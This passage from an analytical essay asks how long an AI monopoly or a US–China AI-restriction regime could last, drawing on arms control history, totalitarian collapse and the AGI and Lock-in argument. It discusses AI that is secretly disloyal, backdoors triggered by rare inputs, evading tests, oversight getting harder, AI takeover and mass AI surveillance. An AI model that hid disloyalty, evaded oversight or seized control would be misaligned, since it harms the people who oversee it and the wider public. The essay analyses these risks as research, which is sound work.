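Friedman reports that AI Futures' analysis gives its proposed deal between the US and China about a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years, which implies a p of 6.3 per cent a year. At that rate, a regime that never missed a covert project would have a 14 per cent chance of lasting thirty years and about a 0.1 per cent chance of lasting a century. With one attempt a year, cutting q from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would raise a regime's chance of lasting a decade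 only from 47 to 51 per cent. A regime run by a single state would avoid the quarrels that the US and China might have, but elections, coups or new leaders could still end it.

### Cheap agreements that ended

Much of arms control has collapsed even though it costs very little. Messmer (2026) finds in *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race* that the US and Russia have ignored, suspended, left or violated a wide range of treaties in the past 20 years. Some strategists had come to think that the treaties on missile defences and medium-range missiles constrained their countries too much. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, took effect in February 2011 and expired in February 2026 with no replacement. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* blames years of diplomatic breakdown.

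Researchers at Uppsala University (2026) found that nearly 40 per cent of arms control agreements have no oversight, and that verified compliance has been declining for thirty years. A monopolist wouldn't need its rivals' continued agreement, but it would need its own officials and allies to stay interested in monitoring. If monitoring found no violations for fifty years, it would look like a waste of money, whether it had deterred them all or could no longer detect them.

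Critics doubt that governments could slow AI down for long, even if they wanted to. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas the only evidence of a dangerous AI project might be the opinions of experts who disagree. In AI Futures' scenario, American and Chinese regulators disagree in 2031 about AI that learns on the job, and the two presidents threaten and yell at each other until they agree on a ban. The paper predicts that governments would refuse a deal with no better procedure for settling disputes, partly because a future leader might be unstable. AI Futures replied that muddling through under its plan would be a significant improvement on the status quo. Forethought adds that presidents will change and that public support for a pause may wane.

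### Why totalitarian states ended

The best evidence about rulers who would accept almost any loss to suppress rivals comes from totalitarian states, which tried to control nearly every part of life. An AI monopoly needn't be totalitarian, but its holder would face some of the same problems. Economist Bryan Caplan examines these states in "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008).

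Caplan finds that totalitarian regimes ended through military defeat or a change of leader. Germany's Nazi government lost a war it had chosen to fight. The Soviet Union and China moderated after Stalin and Mao died, because their successors wanted different things. Hardship doesn't explain the timing, since communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and the reforms began when conditions were comparatively good. In Caplan's view, the new leaders could have kept sacrificing lives and wealth but were unwilling to. If he is right, premise 5, that the holder stays willing to pay, is much more fragile than premise 4. He acknowledges that there are few cases and that the collapse of the Soviet bloc counts as roughly one.

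He thinks contact with freer countries did much of the damage, because senior officials saw that people there were richer and happier. A regime that cut itself off would avoid this but fall behind its neighbours. A world government would have no neighbours, so it could stagnate safely. An AI monopoly that left other countries independent could still be compared with them, and its own elite might notice that people elsewhere resented the monopoly.

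Caplan argues that better surveillance would add little, because the Soviet Union after Stalin kept its population afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The threat to the regime came from secret sceptics inside the ruling party. Brain scans or genetic tests might keep such people out of power, and drugs that stopped ageing could postpone the succession indefinitely. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg, a researcher on long-term risks, suggests that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. Both claims could be right, since most dictators are less secure than Stalin was.

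Totalitarian governments also handled bad news poorly. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Germany was about to invade, and his subordinates had good reason not to insist. An analyst who suspected a covert project might likewise keep quiet if the holder had announced that none existed.

Caplan gives a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least a thousand more. He would lower this to 0.1 per cent if the number of countries doesn't fall, and raise it to 25 per cent if it falls to one. A highly simplified calculation in 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1 per cent. These are guesses about a harsher regime than an AI monopoly. Caplan also thought it highly implausible that the first country with a breakthrough in AI could keep it to itself long enough to realign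 world politics, because modern communications spread ideas quickly. He was writing before AI depended on a few chip factories, which are harder to copy than ideas.

### Storing a goal for a million years

AI might remove the need for human successors altogether. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue that AGI would make it feasible to build an institution that pursued almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Their argument needs four things to be true:

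- The institution can store its goals without losing information.
- It can build AI that pursues those goals.
- The AI keeps pursuing them as it learns about a changing world.
- Nothing outside the institution can destroy it.

They argue only that this is feasible and don't claim that it is likely. They also assume that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance, so their argument applies only after a monopolist has dealt with its nuclear-armed rivals.

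Storing the goals is the easiest part. Suppose each copy of the data has an independent 1 per cent chance of damage each year, and the institution restores the version that most copies share. With three copies, the chance of losing the original is about 0.03 per cent a year, and with eleven it is about 1 in 2 billion. If the copies were on different continents, the data would survive any local disaster. The institution could store whole AI minds as well as written rules, and ask them about cases the rules don't cover.

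But even a perfectly copied goal may turn out to be badly chosen or ambiguous. It is unclear, for example, whether a ban on building the holder's equal would cover a million weak models working together, or people whose brains are linked to computers. AI Futures has a similar problem with its proposed ban on torture and slavery in space. A reader discussing its plan quotes a passage in which AI Futures concedes that advanced AI might have to think hard "to figure out the precise bounds of this".

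Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting many untouched copies of the original AI, telling each about the new situation in a different order, and comparing their verdicts. If the copies couldn't agree, the institution could choose a safe option and keep its AI away from the subject in future. It could even halt philosophy and technological progress. These restrictions would protect its goals, but an AI that avoided unfamiliar ideas might also fail to recognise an unfamiliar kind of computer, which could raise the yearly chance of missing a rival.

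### AI that stays loyal

Nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend, a difficulty called the alignment problem. Finnveden and colleagues accept this, but think a dominant institution would face an easier version. It would only need AI of roughly human ability, with values close to the founders'. It could also use slow and expensive safety methods, because it could stop anyone from competing with AI built less carefully.

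Even a loyal AI might change as it learned. To prevent this, the institution could keep resetting its AI to a tested version, put each decision to a majority vote among several copies, and have less experienced copies supervise the others. Voting protects against random drift, but it doesn't help if the same argument persuades every copy.

Testing could also miss a disloyal AI that behaved well until it saw the two factors of an enormous number, which testers couldn't produce because nobody can factorise numbers that large. Finnveden and colleagues propose supervising the AI closely whenever it meets something so unusual, and reading its internal computations for signs of disloyalty. They think this is more likely than not to become possible for an institution that chose its AI partly for being easy to read. The UK AI Security Institute, though, finds that frontier models are currently getting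 harder to oversee.

They regard alignment and drift as the less certain parts of their argument. They don't expect a failure in either to bring back ordinary politics, because AI with other goals would probably end up in charge. The monopoly might then outlast its human founders, with the AI keeping out rivals for its own purposes.

### Disasters and rebels

Natural disasters are a minor threat. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate of about 1 in 10,000 per century for the chance of a natural catastrophe that would kill everyone or permanently end civilisation. At that rate, an AI-run institution would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving a million years. They expect it to do better, because the worst asteroids and volcanoes kill mainly by blocking sunlight and ruining harvests, and computers can run on nuclear power.

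People are a bigger threat. Coups usually need help from soldiers or police, and a holder whose soldiers and police were loyal AI would not depend on anyone who could be bribed or persuaded. To deal with everyone else, Finnveden and colleagues consider assigning one AI to watch each person constantly. They estimate that enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent in 2022. Watching 8 billion people at that price would cost $700 trillion a year, almost six times today's world output. The price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, and at those rates the cost would drop to 1 per cent of today's output in 11 to 36 years.

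They think an institution would only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, building a rival of similar strength, or leaving for uninhabited parts of space. They are most uncertain about hacking, because a world with one centre of power might be vulnerable to an attack that a divided world would survive.

Holden Karnofsky, who believes AI could make this the most important century in history, was less confident that such institutions could last. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), he called his earlier treatment of the idea "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* is much more thorough, but it is still an argument about technology that doesn't exist, and it says it can't identify and exclude every source of drift.

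A holder wouldn't need all of this at the start. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it could first make itself stable enough to last a few decades, then use that time to prepare to last a few centuries. That would produce the falling yearly risk that a permanent monopoly needs, if the holder survived the risky first decades.

### Handing enforcement to AI

Forethought says in a footnote about banning dangerous algorithms that "perhaps aligned AI could enforce the ban indefinitely". It offers no argument for this and says it worries about the instability. *AGI and Lock-in* does give an argument for indefinite enforcement, but it depends on someone solving alignment.

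Automatic enforcement would replace a political risk that recurs every year with a technical risk that the holder takes mostly once. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the AI is secretly disloyal from the start, and no risk after that. At a political risk of 6.3 per cent a year, the chance that human enforcement has failed passes 10 per cent in under two years. But people could try again after a treaty failed, and they might not be able to if a disloyal AI controlled the data centres and the weapons. The 10 per cent is invented, and a holder would have no record of similar systems from which to estimate the true figure.

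AI might also help a coalition stay together. Countries that don't trust each other's future leaders could jointly design an AI to enforce their compromise, and give it the weapons to do so. They would have to check that none of them had given it a secret loyalty.

Making the monopoly permanent would also prevent its holder from changing its mind. Finnveden and colleagues think it possible that almost nobody would choose to build an institution whose goals they could never revise. An AI could protect a government from revolution while still letting citizens vote on its goals, but then the citizens could vote to end the monopoly. A democratic holder could make its monopoly permanent only by denying future voters that choice.

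### Whether monitoring could ever stop

Both AI Futures and Scher and colleagues want restrictions on AI only until people can build superintelligence safely. A monopolist could reason similarly. It might use its head start to build defences so good that no rival could hurt it, and then stop looking for rivals.

The yearly risk is roughly

n × q × h

where h is the chance that a project which escapes goes on to end the monopoly. Better defences reduce h, so the holder can tolerate a higher q and spend less on searching. If it stopped searching altogether, q would be close to 1. With ten rivals finishing each year, h would then have to be about 1 in 100,000 for the monopoly to have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. The defences would have to be about as reliable as a near-perfect search.

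Finnveden and colleagues give some reason to think a cheap regime could last. Once a coalition has far more loyal AI than everyone else combined, they find it implausible that a new technology would let a powerless group overtake it. Eventually there may also be no major technologies left to discover, so nobody could surprise the coalition with one. But the institution they describe would still watch for weapons of mass destruction, so monitoring might become narrower and cheaper without ever stopping.

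### More places to watch

The number of potential rivals could instead keep growing. Under AI Futures' plan, companies would have to publish new algorithms, including those that governments then banned. Forethought warns that anyone who broke the deal could immediately use all the banned algorithms, and that each year more companies and countries would acquire enough compute to do so. A monopolist could keep its own algorithms secret and limit other people's chips, but it couldn't withdraw algorithms that were already public.

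Some old hardware would also remain untracked. Astral Codex Ten cites AI Futures' estimate that investigators could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The other 1.5 per cent of today's 60 million H100-equivalents would be 900,000, enough for 56 clusters of 16,000 each. Chips kept switched off in dry storage might still work decades later.

Small differences in the trend matter enormously over a century. If the yearly risk starts at 0.1 per cent, the outcomes are:

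| What happens to the risk | Yearly risk after 50 years | After 100 years | No escape in 100 years | No escape in 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 0.1% | 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| Halves every decade as defences improve | 0.003% | 0.0001% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Attempts double every decade | 3% | 64% | Less than 1 in a million | Practically 0 |

For the first few decades, the regime's yearly cost looks more likely to rise than fall. The computing power needed to build a rival AI is already falling, and nobody has demonstrated a defence that makes such an AI harmless. Later the cost could start to fall, since the number of possible rivals on one planet is limited and the monopoly holder's defences might keep improving.

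### Settlement beyond Earth

Leaving Earth would remove that limit. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so a holder on Earth could still send orders to inspectors there. Sending more inspectors would take at least several months with today's rockets, and a rival on Mars could finish a 180-day training run before they arrived. Light takes more than four years to reach Earth from the nearest star other than the Sun. If a project began there, the holder's reply to the first report would arrive over eight years after the project started.

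Every distant settlement would therefore need its own enforcers. Finnveden and colleagues think the settlements could still keep the same goals if each expedition carried AI whose values don't change. Groups that had developed different habits could settle their differences through a procedure fixed before departure. An institution whose only aim was to outlive the Earth could stay within a few neighbouring solar systems.

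But if 1,000 settlements each had a 0.001 per cent chance a year of letting a dangerous rival escape, the chance of an escape from at least one of them would be about 1 per cent a year. The enforcers would also share any flaw in the design they were copied from, and a correction would take years to reach them. Alien civilisations could be as strong as the holder or stronger, though Finnveden and colleagues think any meeting is probably billions of years away.

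The holder could instead forbid space settlement, which would keep the area it had to watch from growing. The brightening Sun will not end complex life on Earth for another one or two billion years, so there would be no hurry to leave. But the holder would have to stop every unauthorised departure that could found a rival civilisation. Even a 90 per cent chance of doing so for a million years would require a yearly risk of failure of no more than about 1 in 10 million.
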